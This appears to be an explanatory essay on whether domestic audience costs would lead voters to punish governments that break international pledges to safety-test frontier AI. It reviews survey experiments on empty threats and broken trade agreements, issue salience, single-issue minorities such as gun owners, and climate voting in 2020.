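# Would voters punish a government for lax conduct on frontier AI? Public attention to AI risk and domestic audience costs

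## What are audience costs, and what must happen before a government pays them?

An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for going back on a public threat or commitment. International relations scholars developed the idea in the 1990s to explain why one government might believe another's threat of war. They have since applied it to states' commitments on trade, the treatment of refugees and climate targets.

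Promises about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, raise the same problem. Suppose a government signs an international pledge to have such systems tested for dangerous capabilities before release, but no court can hear a complaint about a breach and no inspectorate can enter a laboratory. Two years later, a foreign company is about to release a powerful new system, and ministers let a domestic company release its own untested. This is lax conduct, which covers any failure by a government to adopt, enforce or honour safety rules for frontier AI. Foreign governments can protest or drop their own pledges in return. The home public is one of the few other parties that can penalise the breach, because it can vote the ministers out. How much the pledge restrains ministers depends a good deal on whether they expect voters to punish a breach.

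### Fearon's argument

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), the political scientist James Fearon models an international crisis as a war of attrition, in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The crisis starts when a leader makes a public commitment by issuing a demand, perhaps while moving troops. A leader who then retreats loses the thing in dispute, and that loss is the same whenever the retreat comes. Snyder and Borghard's critique of the theory, *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), explains that Fearon separates this loss from the costs that the crisis itself creates. One of these is punishment by a domestic audience that has watched its leader threaten and then retreat, and it grows as the confrontation goes on.

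The rival government can see all this. It can infer that a leader who would suffer at home for retreating is unlikely to bluff, and that the leader, having made the threat, has a new reason to fight. The rival therefore believes the threat and may give way. The economist Thomas Schelling had compared such tactics to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car.

In *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, Tomz (2009) models audience costs with a short game. Leader A may challenge Leader B for a prize worth 1. B can concede, which gives A the prize, or resist. If B resists, A must either fight, for a payoff of warA, or back down, for a payoff of d, which reflects the political reaction at home. B should believe the challenge only if d is lower than warA. Suppose, for illustration, that warA is −0.3. If voters don't mind a retreat, d is 0, A would rather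 retreat than fight, and B can safely resist. If voters would punish a retreat enough to make d −0.5, A would rather fight, and B concedes unless the prize is worth a war to B.

In Fearon's model, visible military strength has no direct effect on who backs down once a crisis is under way, because both sides took it into account before they started. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, and he expected democracies to have stronger audiences. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, objects that most autocrats also depend on people who can remove them, such as a politburo or a military junta.

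Audience costs can arise without a threat of war. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes leaders who fail to follow through on a "threat or commitment", and distinguishes two ways a leader can show they are serious. Leaders can sink costs by spending money at the outset, as a government does when it builds an expensive AI testing institute. They can also tie their hands by creating a penalty for later retreat, as a government tries to do when it promises the world that it will test AI.

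A government that has made a pledge weighs the penalty at home against what it would gain from a breach, such as faster growth or a lead over a rival. If the penalty is larger, it keeps its word, and other governments that can see this have less reason to fear that they are restraining themselves alone. *Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2012) describes how scholars extended the theory to treaties in this way. Treaties may even give the audience more reasons for anger, since people and firms plan around legal commitments and many of them dislike law-breaking in itself.

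The closest parallel to a voluntary AI pledge is probably the Paris Agreement on climate change, under which states set their own targets and nobody can fine them for missing one. In 2021 the United States promised to cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to 50–52% below the 2005 level by 2030. In *Do Pledges Bind?*, Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024) argue that voters don't have to master climate policy to use a public target like this, because a country is either on track or not, and they can punish a politician who leaves it off track. They add that this may work less well when pledges are vague. This could matter a great deal for AI, because a government can visibly break a promise to test every system above a stated size before release, but it is hard to say what would count as breaking a promise to develop AI responsibly.

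### The broken promise and the policy itself

A government that breaks a pledge can lose support for two reasons. The inconsistency cost is the support it loses because people object to a leader breaking their word, whatever they think of the policy. The policy cost is the support it loses because people dislike the policy itself, whether or not anyone made a promise. Only the inconsistency cost depends on the pledge. If a government would lose just as many votes for skipping safety tests had it never signed a pledge to run them, the pledge adds no electoral penalty.

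Chaudoin illustrates the difference with a worker who will lose her job if her representative lowers tariffs. Even if a free trade agreement requires the lower tariff, she is unlikely to complain when her government violates it. The equivalent for AI might be an employee of a company that the testing rules are holding back.

Invented figures show how the two costs combine. Suppose that skipping the tests would lower a government's approval among people who want strict rules by 3 points if it had never made a pledge, and by 5 points if it had. The policy cost is then 3 points and the inconsistency cost is 2. Among people who want light rules, skipping the tests might raise its approval by 3 points. Even if these people dislike broken promises just as much, which would reduce the gain by 2 points, the government would still be 1 point ahead with them.

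Theorists have suggested that people might mind the inconsistency itself because a leader who bluffs damages the country's credibility in later negotiations or looks incompetent. Snyder and Borghard doubt that the public will often care more about a gap between a government's words and actions than about the substance of what it did. They think the people who punish a leader for abandoning a threat mostly wanted it carried out anyway. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) point out in *Decomposing Audience Costs* that, in experiments, some of the people who punish a leader for an empty threat object to the threat of force itself. An AI pledge has no exact equivalent of that objection, though some voters will resent a government for having signed one.

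### Concern and salience

Concern is how worried people say they are when a pollster asks them about a danger. Salience is how much weight an issue has in people's thinking, and above all in their vote, when nobody prompts them. People can easily be very concerned about an issue that has no salience for them. For example, a woman may truthfully tell a pollster that she is very worried about an AI catastrophe, meaning harm from AI on the scale of mass death, loss of human control or extinction. At the election she does not think about AI and votes, as she always has, for whichever party she trusts to bring down her household bills.

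*On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien 2003) describes salience using standard models of voting. For each issue, a voter takes the distance between her position and a politician's and multiplies it by the weight she gives the issue. She adds up the results and prefers the politician with the lowest total. Salience here means these weights, which sum to 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman above is 9 away from the government and 1 away from the opposition on AI, on a scale from 0 to 10. On household bills, she is 2 away from the government and 5 away from the opposition. She votes for the party with the smaller weighted total. With all her weight on bills, the totals are 2 for the government and 5 for the opposition, so she votes for the government despite their huge disagreement about AI. If she moves a tenth of the weight to AI, the totals become 2.7 and 4.6, and she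 still votes for the government. She switches only if AI carries more than 3/11 of the weight, about 27%. If the opposition were also 9 away from her on AI, no amount of weight on the issue would give her a reason to switch, because the two parties would be equally bad on it.

Pollsters cannot observe these weights directly, so they usually ask people to name the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien objects that the answers mix an issue's importance with how badly it is going. People who care a lot about an issue but think the government handles it well will name something else, and an issue can drop down the list because another one got worse. Pollsters can instead ask people how much an issue matters to them, but respondents can then call every issue very important, as Alexander Kustov and James Dennison mention in an explainer for the political science site Good Authority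 (2024).

### From a lapse to a lost vote

Before a lax government pays at the polls, and before the prospect of paying can restrain it, five things have to happen:

1. People notice the lapse.
2. They blame the government for it.
3. They disapprove.
4. They give the issue enough weight to change their vote.
5. The leader foresees this when deciding what to do.

Weeks states the conditions differently because she focuses on military threats and autocracies. She asks whether an audience can and will coordinate to punish the leader, whether it thinks worse of backing down than of never having threatened, and whether outsiders can see that punishment is possible. In a democracy, elections and free speech provide most of the coordination, and getting voters' attention is harder.

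Casler and colleagues reasonably assume that voters can learn whether their country is meeting its climate target, since news media cover the subject heavily and outside bodies estimate every country's emissions. Voters may find it harder to learn about lax conduct on AI. A skipped safety test happens inside a company, and most voters would hear of it only if an auditor, a journalist, a whistleblower or an opposition politician revealed it.

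Leaders can often avoid blame even after the news is out. According to Snyder and Borghard, leaders have backed out of threats by claiming that the opponent's action was not the kind the threat covered, that some minor measure had already fulfilled it, or that the real response would come later. A minister could use the same excuses for an AI pledge, for instance by arguing that the untested system was only an update or that the company's own checks were good enough. A minister can usually blame someone else, too. Some of the British members of parliament whom Tomz and three of his students interviewed in 2006 thought that democratic leaders were safer than dictators after a failed threat because democratic leaders can share the blame.

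Disapproval depends on the two costs described above, and it may not appear if enough people liked what the government did. Weight then matters as Wlezien's model describes, with the addition that a voter who was already going to vote against the government has no vote left to withdraw.

Whether leaders expect punishment is a separate question from whether voters would punish them. Tomz's team described an invasion of one foreign country by another to 47 members of parliament. Of the 27 who heard that the prime minister had threatened to intervene and then done nothing, 59% expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15% of the 20 who heard that the prime minister had stayed out from the start. The groups are small, and politicians may well expect voters to watch a war more closely than a technical agreement. Leaders can also misjudge the public. A leader who underrates the public's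 anger breaks the pledge and is punished, while one who overrates it keeps a pledge that voters would have let them break. Leaders who judge it correctly avoid the breach, so the punishment never happens and nobody can measure it, which is why researchers have turned to survey experiments.

A worked example shows how quickly the conditions reduce a penalty. The numbers are invented for easy arithmetic and are not estimates. A government leads 52 to 48 and has just broken an AI pledge. Half of the voters for whom AI decides the vote notice. Half of those who notice blame the government and disapprove, and a quarter of that group were not already voting against it. These remaining voters, one in sixteen of those for whom AI decides the vote, switch to the opposition.

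| | AI decides the vote of 4% | AI decides the vote of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the lapse | 2% | 15% |
| Also blame the government | 1% | 7.5% |
| Were not already voting against it, and switch | 0.25% | 1.875% |
| New result | 51.75 to 48.25 | 50.125 to 49.875 |
| Fall in the lead | 0.5 points | 3.75 points |

Each voter who switches cuts the government's lead by two votes, because the government loses one and its opponent gains one. At 4%, the effect would be small. Even if every one of those voters noticed and blamed the government, only 1% of all voters would switch and the lead would fall to 2 points. At 30% the government survives by a quarter of a point, and above 32% it loses. The starting margin matters as much as any other factor: a government ahead by 50.1 to 49.9 would lose office over the 0.25% in the first column.

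The example treats the four fractions as independent, which they are not. If AI decided the votes of 30% of the electorate, newspapers would presumably cover it more, and more of those voters would hear about a lapse. If three quarters of them noticed instead of half, 2.8% of the electorate would switch and the government would lose office. But the share who notice could also fall as more people vote on AI, because the few who do so when hardly anybody else does are likely to follow it closely, and those who join them later may not.

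### Who the audience is

Salience changes who is watching as well as how many. In *Audience, agenda setting, and issue salience in international negotiations* (*Cooperation and Conflict*, 2021), Holger Janusch argues that most of the literature had not examined the audience itself. He defines it as the individuals and social groups that can punish a government and that also pay attention to the issue under negotiation. When salience is low, the audience consists of interest groups and the attentive public, the minority who follow the issue closely and may act on it. As salience rises, more of the general electorate joins them.

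Janusch expects audience costs to be higher when an issue is salient, partly because more people are paying attention and partly because the general public differs from interest groups and the attentive public. He argues that the general public tends to value national honour more, know less about the issue and have less definite preferences. A lobbyist for an AI company knows whether she wants a testing rule and will judge a breach accordingly. Someone who has never thought about testing rules has little to go on except that the government broke its word. Chaudoin's survey on trade policy fits this, since news of a broken agreement mainly affected respondents who had no opinion on trade.

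On this account, a government that breaks an AI pledge while few voters are watching answers mostly to developers, investors, researchers and safety campaigners. These people have firm but conflicting views, so they impose largely a policy cost on the government, and some of them reward it.

The account is less convincing once an issue has been salient for a while. Wlezien takes an important issue to be one on which people have meaningful opinions. By the time AI decides many votes, much of the electorate may have taken sides on it, perhaps along party lines. Chaudoin's results suggest that such voters would react to the policy itself and care rather little about whether the government kept its promise. Janusch's reasoning seems to fit best just after an issue becomes prominent, when millions of people are paying attention and few have made up their minds. Later, a large audience can still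 do a government a lot of damage, but whether it punishes laxity or strictness will depend on which it has come to dislike.

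## Do voters punish leaders who go back on international commitments?

In survey experiments, voters punish leaders who break international commitments, sometimes heavily. Americans disapprove much more often of a president who threatens an invader and then does nothing than of one who stays out of the conflict. Fewer researchers have tested broken agreements, which are closer to a pledge on AI. Reactions to those seem to depend on what people already think of the policy. Participants also learn of the broken commitment from the researchers, whereas voters may never hear about a breach of an AI pledge.

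### Empty threats

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, designed the experiment that many later researchers have adapted. At the time, scholars disagreed even about whether an empty threat would hurt or help a leader at home. Some expected the public to punish it, others thought people would care only about how the crisis ended, and a few thought the public might reward the leader for at least trying.

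In Tomz's experiment, a nationally representative sample of 1,127 American adults in 2004 read about a country that sends its army to take over a neighbour. Tomz randomly varied the attacker's strength, motives and form of government, and whether the invasion would affect American safety and the economy, so that the result would not depend on any one detail of the story. Half of the participants read that the president stayed out, and the other half read that the president made a threat and did not carry it out. In both versions the attacker conquered its neighbour.

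Among people who read about the president who stayed out, 33% disapproved, compared with 49% of those who read about the empty threat. Tomz treats this 16-point difference as the audience cost, with a range of 10 to 22 points allowing for the margin of error. The cost was larger when the president had escalated further before retreating, and especially clear among politically active citizens.

A 16-point penalty for backing down does not by itself make a threat believable. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz did not compare this penalty with the penalty for going to war, which leaves open whether the leader would rather fight. They ran two large experiments that measured approval after every outcome, including war. Likewise, the prospect of losing 16 points for dropping safety tests will not hold a government to its AI pledge if it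 expects to lose 20 for keeping them, perhaps because a large employer has threatened to move abroad.

### Breaking a promise in either direction

Only one of Tomz's two presidents had threatened war, and some people dislike the threat itself, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of inconsistency. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) addressed this in *Backing Out or Backing In* by adding a president who promises to stay out of the conflict and then joins it. They kept Tomz's invasion story and recruited 2,226 Americans online in the summer of 2014. The table gives the share who approved of each president.

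| What the president said first | Then used no force | Then used force |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out | 51% | 41% |
| Threatened to send troops | 29% | 53% |

Each column compares two presidents who took the same action after saying different things. When neither used force, the one who had made a threat did 22 points worse than the one who had promised to stay out. When both used force, the one who had promised to stay out did 12 points worse.

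Suppose that voters penalize a broken word equally in either direction, and that they penalize a threat equally whether or not troops follow. The president who backs out then receives both penalties. The president who backs in is penalized only for the broken word, and is compared with a president who is penalized for making a threat. Both gaps fit a penalty of 17 points for the broken word and 5 for the threat. If those assumptions are roughly right, most of the penalty for an empty threat is for inconsistency.

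Levy and colleagues suggest other reasons for the gap between 22 and 12. Participants may have taken the promise to stay out as applying only for now, whereas the threat stated exactly what would trigger it. That would support Casler and colleagues' worry that voters will find it hard to punish a government for breaking a vague pledge.

A good excuse raised approval considerably. Some participants read that the president had received new information that the war was not in America's interest, and that military experts agreed. This raised approval of the president who backed out from 29% to 65%, 14 points higher than for the president who had stayed out all along. With the equivalent excuse, approval of the president who backed in rose to 51%, about the same as for the president who had threatened and fought.

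Ministers who drop an AI pledge will offer an excuse, perhaps that a foreign rival has caught up and that their advisers now think the tests do more harm than good. The excuse would probably help them less than it helped the president in the experiment, because Levy and colleagues presented the experts' agreement as a fact that nobody disputed. AI researchers would disagree in public, and opposition politicians would quote the ones who objected.

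*Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) found no sign that party loyalty protects a leader who makes an empty threat. During the 2016 presidential transition, respondents read about such a threat by Donald Trump, Barack Obama or an unnamed president. Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally. Both named presidents could reduce the damage by saying that backing down was in America's interest, and even Democrats accepted this from Trump. But Trump had not yet taken office, so Republicans had no record in government to defend. A Republican who disapproves of how Trump handled one crisis may also still vote for him over any Democrat.

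### Broken agreements

Chaudoin's experiment, published in 2014, comes closest to the case of an AI pledge. He recruited Americans, whose average age was only 32, through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short tasks. They read about an invented American company that makes metal brackets. A European company has begun to sell similar brackets for less, and the president has to decide whether to restrict imports.

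Everyone read that Arena would have to lay off workers if builders bought the foreign brackets. Chaudoin then varied the argument against the restrictions. One group read none. Another read that restrictions would violate free trade agreements and that Europe would sue at the World Trade Organization (WTO). A third read that more expensive brackets would force construction companies to lay off workers. The last group read a deliberately empty argument, that the restrictions would have bad consequences and were not worth the cost. The president then imposed the restrictions.

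Approval was 69% among people who read no opposing argument and about 11 points lower, at 58%, among those who read about the trade agreements. It was about 1 point lower among those who read the argument about construction jobs and about 4 points lower among those who read the empty argument, and chance could explain either difference.

Chaudoin also asked many participants whether the government should encourage international trade, discourage it or do neither. He treated those who answered "neither" as having no opinion.

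| View on trade | Approved, no opposing argument | Approved, told of the breach | Fall in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage it | 57.6% | 52.4% | 5.2 points |
| Neither | 73.5% | 59.5% | 14.0 points |
| Discourage it | 95.2% | 88.9% | 6.3 points |

People with a view on trade reacted rather little to the breach. Nearly nine in ten of those who wanted less trade approved of the president even after reading that the restrictions broke an agreement. Their approval was far higher than that of trade supporters who read about the same restrictions with no mention of an agreement. Across the whole sample, views on trade explained about 11 times as much of the variation in approval as the argument people had read.

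Chaudoin describes a real case with a similar pattern. Kenya joined the International Criminal Court in 2005, and the court later pursued six Kenyan politicians over the violence that followed the 2007 election. Kenya's commitment to the court was the same across the country, but support for the court's actions varied by region. In a January 2012 poll, 82% of people in the western region of Nyanza were happy that the court was pursuing the politicians, compared with only 44% in the Central region, where the incumbent had drawn some of his strongest support.

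His evidence that people without an opinion react more strongly is weaker than it looks. It compares 83 people who read no opposing argument with 79 who read about the breach. He found a fall of 14 points, but a difference that large would occur by chance about 6 times in 100 if the breach had no effect. The fall was about 9 points larger than among supporters of trade, but the standard error of that difference, calculated from his figures, is also about 9 points. Some people who answered "neither" may also have had a firm opinion that governments should leave trade alone.

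In a follow-up, he prompted half of the participants to think about unemployment and foreign competition, to make them lean against trade. The breach cut approval by 2 points among them and by 10 points among the rest. This fits his account, but each group had fewer than 125 people and neither fall was statistically significant.

Chaudoin also tested why people mind a breach. Some participants read that the trade restrictions meant going back on America's word, some that Europe would retaliate, and some that a WTO court would rule them illegal. Each version cut approval by 10 to 12 points, though the result for going back on America's word was the least certain. A voluntary AI pledge has no court behind it. Foreign governments might retaliate by dropping their own pledges, but voters would notice that harm less easily than a tariff on American goods. Disapproval of a broken AI pledge would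 therefore depend more on people's dislike of broken promises, which was only part of what moved Chaudoin's participants.

### If most people have no firm view on AI

If most people have no firm view on how strictly governments should test frontier AI, Chaudoin's figures suggest that voters could punish a breach more than his respondents did. A quarter of those respondents took neither side on trade, and the average fall across his three groups, weighted by size, was just under 8 points. If 70% of the public took neither side on AI testing, and the rest split evenly between strict and light rules, the same reactions would produce a fall of between 11 and 12 points.

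This estimate has a serious weakness, because people without an opinion also reacted to the empty argument. The empty argument lowered their approval by about 8 points, and the breach lowered it by only 6 points more, a difference that chance could easily explain. They may have been reacting to the presence of any objection. If only the additional effect of the breach counts, approval in the hypothetical public falls by between 4 and 5 points.

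Chaudoin thinks this matters outside experiments, since supporters and opponents of any important decision will put many arguments to the public. People who have never thought about AI testing may be annoyed to hear that the government broke a promise, then be reassured by a minister soon afterwards. They are also the least likely to read the news about it.

### The historians' objection

Historical studies of real crises have found little evidence of audience costs. Fearon illustrated his theory with John F. Kennedy's televised speech on the blockade of Cuba in 1962. He argued that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev should have seen that Kennedy could hardly back down in front of the American public, and that this should have helped persuade Khrushchev to concede. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) summarise the evidence against this in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*. The historian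 Marc Trachtenberg (2012) concluded that Khrushchev did not take American domestic politics seriously into account, and Snyder and Borghard (2011) concluded that he behaved as though he did not understand the pressure on Kennedy.

Snyder and Borghard examined other crises too and found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat. They also argue that people worry roughly as much about their country's reputation and honour whether or not the leader has made an explicit threat.

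Defenders of the theory reply that leaders avoid backing down when they expect punishment for it, so those who do back down in public mostly have little to fear. Takei and colleagues add that an opponent facing a leader with high audience costs should give way early, so no crisis occurs that historians could study.

This explains well why historians find few leaders who were punished. It is less convincing for Cuba, where the crisis did happen and the evidence concerns what Khrushchev was thinking. It also means the historical record is consistent with both strong and weak audience costs.

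The same selection could affect which AI pledges governments make. A government that expected voters to punish a breach severely might refuse to sign, or might insist on wording that nobody could show it had broken. Many existing pledges would then be ones that ministers think they can drop without much punishment from voters.

Takei and colleagues tested whether people expect a foreign public to punish its leader for failing to carry out a threat. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 Americans to imagine that Country A objects to an American military base in a neighbouring country. Some read that Country A's leader threatened to remove the base by force, and others read that the leader made no threat. In both versions, the United States kept the base and Country A did nothing. The researchers then asked whether the people of Country A would approve of how their leader handled the situation.

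The share who thought so was 28.6 points lower after an empty threat. This figure measures Americans' guesses about an imaginary foreign public, not actual punishment of a leader. The drop was 27 points when Country A was a democracy and 30 points when it was a dictatorship, with no reliable difference between the two. Experiments in China and Russia have also found audience costs. Among the British members of parliament whom Tomz and his students interviewed, 46% thought a democratic leader was more likely to lose power after backing down, 32% thought a dictator was, and 22% saw no difference.

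These results suggest that foreigners can understand audience costs when asked about them. They don't show that Khrushchev should have been thinking about American voters, or that a foreign government deciding whether to trust a British AI pledge will think about British voters. The question directs attention to the foreign public, which Khrushchev seems not to have considered unprompted.

### Experiments supply the attention

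A similar problem affects the experiments on voters. Researchers show the broken commitment to every participant meant to react to it, and they remove most distractions. Chaudoin's participants spent a little over a minute on average reading about the brackets, and he discarded anyone who spent less than five seconds. At the end of the survey, which took most people under ten minutes, he gave them a list of four arguments and asked which opposing argument they had read. A third of those who had read about the trade agreements could not pick it out.

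Voters may pay almost no attention to a lapse in AI testing. Bearce and Cook (2015), who study environmental agreements, say audience cost theory assumes that citizens can observe a breach as well as punish it. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that the theory requires a free press, because without one the public has no reliable way to learn how a leader's foreign policy turned out. Chaudoin notes that people usually know whether their country has gone to war but find it hard to tell whether it is complying with an agreement, and that democracies often disguise their trade barriers.

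The national fall in approval is roughly the fall among people who hear the news multiplied by the share who hear it. If everyone heard of a breach and reacted as Tomz's participants did, approval would fall by 16 points. If 5% heard of it, approval would fall by 0.8 points, which an ordinary opinion poll could not detect.

The fall could be smaller still, because the 5% who notice a lapse in AI testing probably already have strong views about AI. If they reacted like Chaudoin's participants with a view on trade, approval would fall by about 0.3 points. Tomz's finding that politically active people punish empty threats especially clearly doesn't contradict this, because people can be active in politics without a settled view on a particular issue, and his story concerned an unnamed country that nobody could have had an opinion about.

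Tomz, Chaudoin, and Levy and colleagues asked participants whether they approved of how the president had handled one episode. Even those who noticed and disapproved did not have to weigh that episode against the cost of living or decide whether the other party would have done better.

For an issue that few people follow, the experiments are most useful as a guide to how voters might react once a whistleblower or an opposition campaign has made a breach widely known. They may understate that reaction, since participants read a few sentences once and a real scandal can run for weeks. They don't measure how likely a breach is to become widely known, or how many voters would still care on election day.

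They may also miss one way a pledge could matter. All of Chaudoin's participants knew that the president had restricted imports, whether or not they had read about the trade agreements. But if a company skipped an AI safety test, newspapers might not report it at all unless a pledge let them write that the government had broken its word. A pledge could therefore lead more people to hear about the lapse. Some of them would be angry about the missing test but indifferent to the promise, so the pledge could raise the policy cost as well as adding an inconsistency cost.

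## Do issues that few voters rank highly ever decide elections?

An issue that few voters rank highly can decide an election, but only if the race is close and enough of the voters who care about it are not already committed to a party. It can also change what politicians do without changing who wins. Research on gun control and climate change gives a rough idea of how many voters it takes.

### One vote for many policies

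In April 2013 the US Senate failed to pass an amendment requiring background checks on gun sales at gun shows and online. Four months earlier, a gunman had murdered 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. VoxEU's *Guns and votes* (2013) cites one poll with 86% support for such checks and another with 92% support for checks on all buyers. President Obama asked how something could have 90% support "and yet not happen".

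Part of the answer is that people have only one vote to judge a politician on everything. A man who wants background checks may care more about taxes and vote again for a senator who opposes the checks, just as the woman who worries about AI votes on household bills. If most supporters of the checks are like him, the senator can safely ignore them.

The economists Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate argued in 2008 that ballot initiatives can solve the problem of candidate elections bundling many issues together, because they let citizens vote on one policy separately. In November 2024, Donald Trump won the popular vote after promising to roll back the country's main climate law, but environmental ballot measures passed in both Democratic and Republican states, Grist reported. Voters are unlikely to get a separate vote on an international AI pledge.

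Party loyalty reduces the number of votes at stake. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) estimates that roughly a third of American voters are die-hard Democrats and another third are die-hard Republicans. They may disagree with their party on some issues and vote for it anyway. In Good Authority's *Why are American politics so volatile*, political scientists find that voters know which positions go with which party but don't adopt all of their own party's positions.

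### Issue publics

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse described "issue publics", groups of people who have settled views on a particular topic. Krosnick (1990), in *Government policy and citizen passion*, found that Americans form many small issue publics, each passionate about a single issue, and that most people belong to very few. Members think about their issue often, hold views on it that change little over the years, see presidential candidates as further apart on it, and choose between them on that basis.

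In surveys, climate change is much more strongly linked to vote choice among people who care a lot about it. In 2020, Joe Biden led Trump by 75 points among the 46% of voters who rated climate change "very important", according to The Jerusalem Post, reporting on a study by Matthew Burgess and colleagues. Burgess (2024), in *Putting climate on the ballot*, adds that 67% of voters rated it either "very" or "somewhat" important, and that 77% of them backed Biden. It follows that Biden won only about 55% of those who rated it "somewhat important".

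The pattern was similar four years later. Fox News (2024) found that Kamala Harris beat Trump by 78% to 20% among voters who were "very" concerned about the effects of climate change in their community, but only by 54% to 44% among the "somewhat" concerned.

These gaps probably exaggerate the effect of caring about climate change, because Democrats are more likely than Republicans to call it very important, and most Democrats would have voted for Biden or Harris anyway. The 46% is also much larger than an issue public in Krosnick's sense, since fewer than 5% of Americans in Gallup's 2023 and 2024 surveys named climate change as the country's most important problem.

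Issue publics may be even narrower than scholars long assumed. An illustrator angry about copyright and a father worried about his daughter's chatbot both care about AI, but neither necessarily cares whether the government keeps an international promise to test frontier systems.

### Quiet politics

When few voters follow a subject, organised interests have more influence over the rules. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) studied corporate takeover rules in several countries and found that organised managers largely got the rules they wanted, more through their lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators than through campaign donations. In one of his cases, managers dominated a Dutch committee on takeovers. According to Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011), the committee succeeded from the managers' point of view because its results protected their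 defences against hostile takeovers.

AI testing seems well suited to quiet politics. AI companies know more than anyone else about their own systems, so a government that wants testing rules will probably ask them for experts. If it later relaxes the rules, it can say it is following those experts' advice.

*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) argues that groups with less money can win by attracting public attention and concern, mainly through media coverage. For example, Swiss business interests were united against popular initiatives on immigration and executive pay, and lost both. Firms are also weaker when they disagree. After the financial crisis, once it was clear that the British government would impose structural reforms on large banks, each bank concentrated on its own problems. AI companies might divide in the same way if those that already test carefully want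 the government to make their rivals do the same.

However, business can still win when the public is paying attention. Swiss business associations helped turn the public against an initiative for an inheritance tax by arguing that it would kill small and medium-sized companies. Powerful Danish trade unions also benefit from quiet politics, using the same methods as business. A well-organised group can do well on a subject most people ignore, even without much money.

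### How gun owners beat the majority

American supporters of gun rights are the standard example of such a group. The political scientist Kristin Goss described them in 2006 as a "highly motivated, intense minority" facing a "relatively apathetic majority". The National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns almost entirely on guns, had about 4 million members in 2012. Lobbyists spent only about 2% as much on gun regulation as on finance and insurance.

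Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2019), in *The Tyranny of the Single Minded*, tested whether such minorities influence US senators. Senators serve six-year terms, and a third of the seats come up for election every two years, so on any vote the researchers could compare senators near the end of their terms with senators who had years left.

They expected Democrats, who mostly favour gun control, to vote against it more often as their elections approached. They expected Republicans to vote for environmental protection more often, because that issue also has a passionate minority on one side. They expected no change on abortion, where passionate minorities of similar size oppose each other.

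| Issue | Votes studied | Change in a senator's last two years before re-election |
|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 1994–2012 | Democrats 7 to 10 points more likely to vote pro-gun |
| Environment | 1971–2012 | Republicans 1 to 2 points more likely to vote pro-environment |
| Abortion | 1997–2012 | No significant change in either party |

Tom Harkin, a Democrat from Iowa, voted on gun legislation 11 times. His only pro-gun vote came in 2008, the only time he faced such a vote within two years of an election. Across the Senate, the shift toward pro-gun votes near elections appeared only among Democrats who were running again and did not hold very safe seats. It also appeared only in states where the pro-gun minority, measured by subscriptions to gun magazines, was of middling size. In the researchers' model, a senator can ignore a very small minority and will side with a very large one throughout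 the term.

The effect is modest, at 7 to 10 points. The same economists estimated it at 15 to 19 points in an earlier version of the study. If 17 of 50 Democratic senators are close to re-election, an increase of 7 to 10 points changes between one and two votes. The background checks amendment fell short of the 60 votes it needed by more than that. Most of the opposition must have come from senators who would have voted against it at any point in their terms, perhaps partly because the gun minority in their states was too large to defy.

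The evidence on Republicans and the environment may also be out of date. *When Republicans stopped moderating to win* (smotus) describes newer research by Mike Cowburn and Sean Theriault, who find that Republican senators seem to have stopped moderating in election years since the rise of the Tea Party, perhaps because they fear more conservative primary challengers.

Bouton and colleagues' results suggest that politicians change their behaviour because they expect voters to punish them over guns, an issue that fewer than 2% of Americans name as the country's most important problem. Their data cannot show whether any senator would have lost a seat over it.

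People worried about AI may find it hard to copy gun owners. Organisations like the NRA tell their members how each senator voted, and remind senators that members will vote on that issue alone. This works best when there is a public vote to report, but a government can neglect an AI pledge without holding one, for example by not asking a company for its test results. Gun owners also have a personal stake because the law affects something they own, whereas an AI catastrophe is a danger that everyone shares and nobody has experienced.

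The gun lobby also had a weak opponent. Goss called gun control a "missing movement", because groups that favour it have far fewer members and less intense support. Campaigners for strict AI rules face companies with a great deal to lose, along with their employees and investors. If enough of these people also vote on AI, they could cancel out the voters who want strict rules, as the two sides do on abortion.

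Gun owners in 2013 were mostly trying to stop new laws, which took only 41 senators, whereas people who want new AI rules have to assemble a majority. Those defending an existing AI law would be in a better position, though a minister might be able to stop enforcing it without a vote.

### Did climate change decide the 2020 election?

Climate change resembles AI risk more closely than guns do, because many people worry about it, much of the harm lies in the future, and few voters rank it first. Burgess and colleagues nevertheless argue that Trump probably lost the 2020 election because of climate change.

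In *Climate change opinion and recent presidential elections* (2024), Burgess's team uses surveys of thousands of voters from 2016 and 2020 to estimate how well people's views on climate change predict their vote, after adjusting for demographics and opinions on other issues. They then calculate how the popular vote might have changed if voters had viewed the parties' climate policies differently. They report that climate opinion could have moved the national margin in 2020 by 3 points or more towards Biden, enough to change the winner in their model of the Electoral College. Biden won Georgia by about 0.2% of the vote and Wisconsin by about 0.6%.

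Burgess offers some guesses about how an issue that so few people put first could have had this effect. The election was close, so a small effect was enough. Some voters may also connect climate change with things they care about more, such as their health or the economy. And a candidate who denies well-established science may make moderate voters doubt his judgement in general. The same could happen to a minister who dismisses the risks of AI, though the effect would probably be weaker, because experts disagree far more about the risk of an AI catastrophe than about whether the climate is changing.

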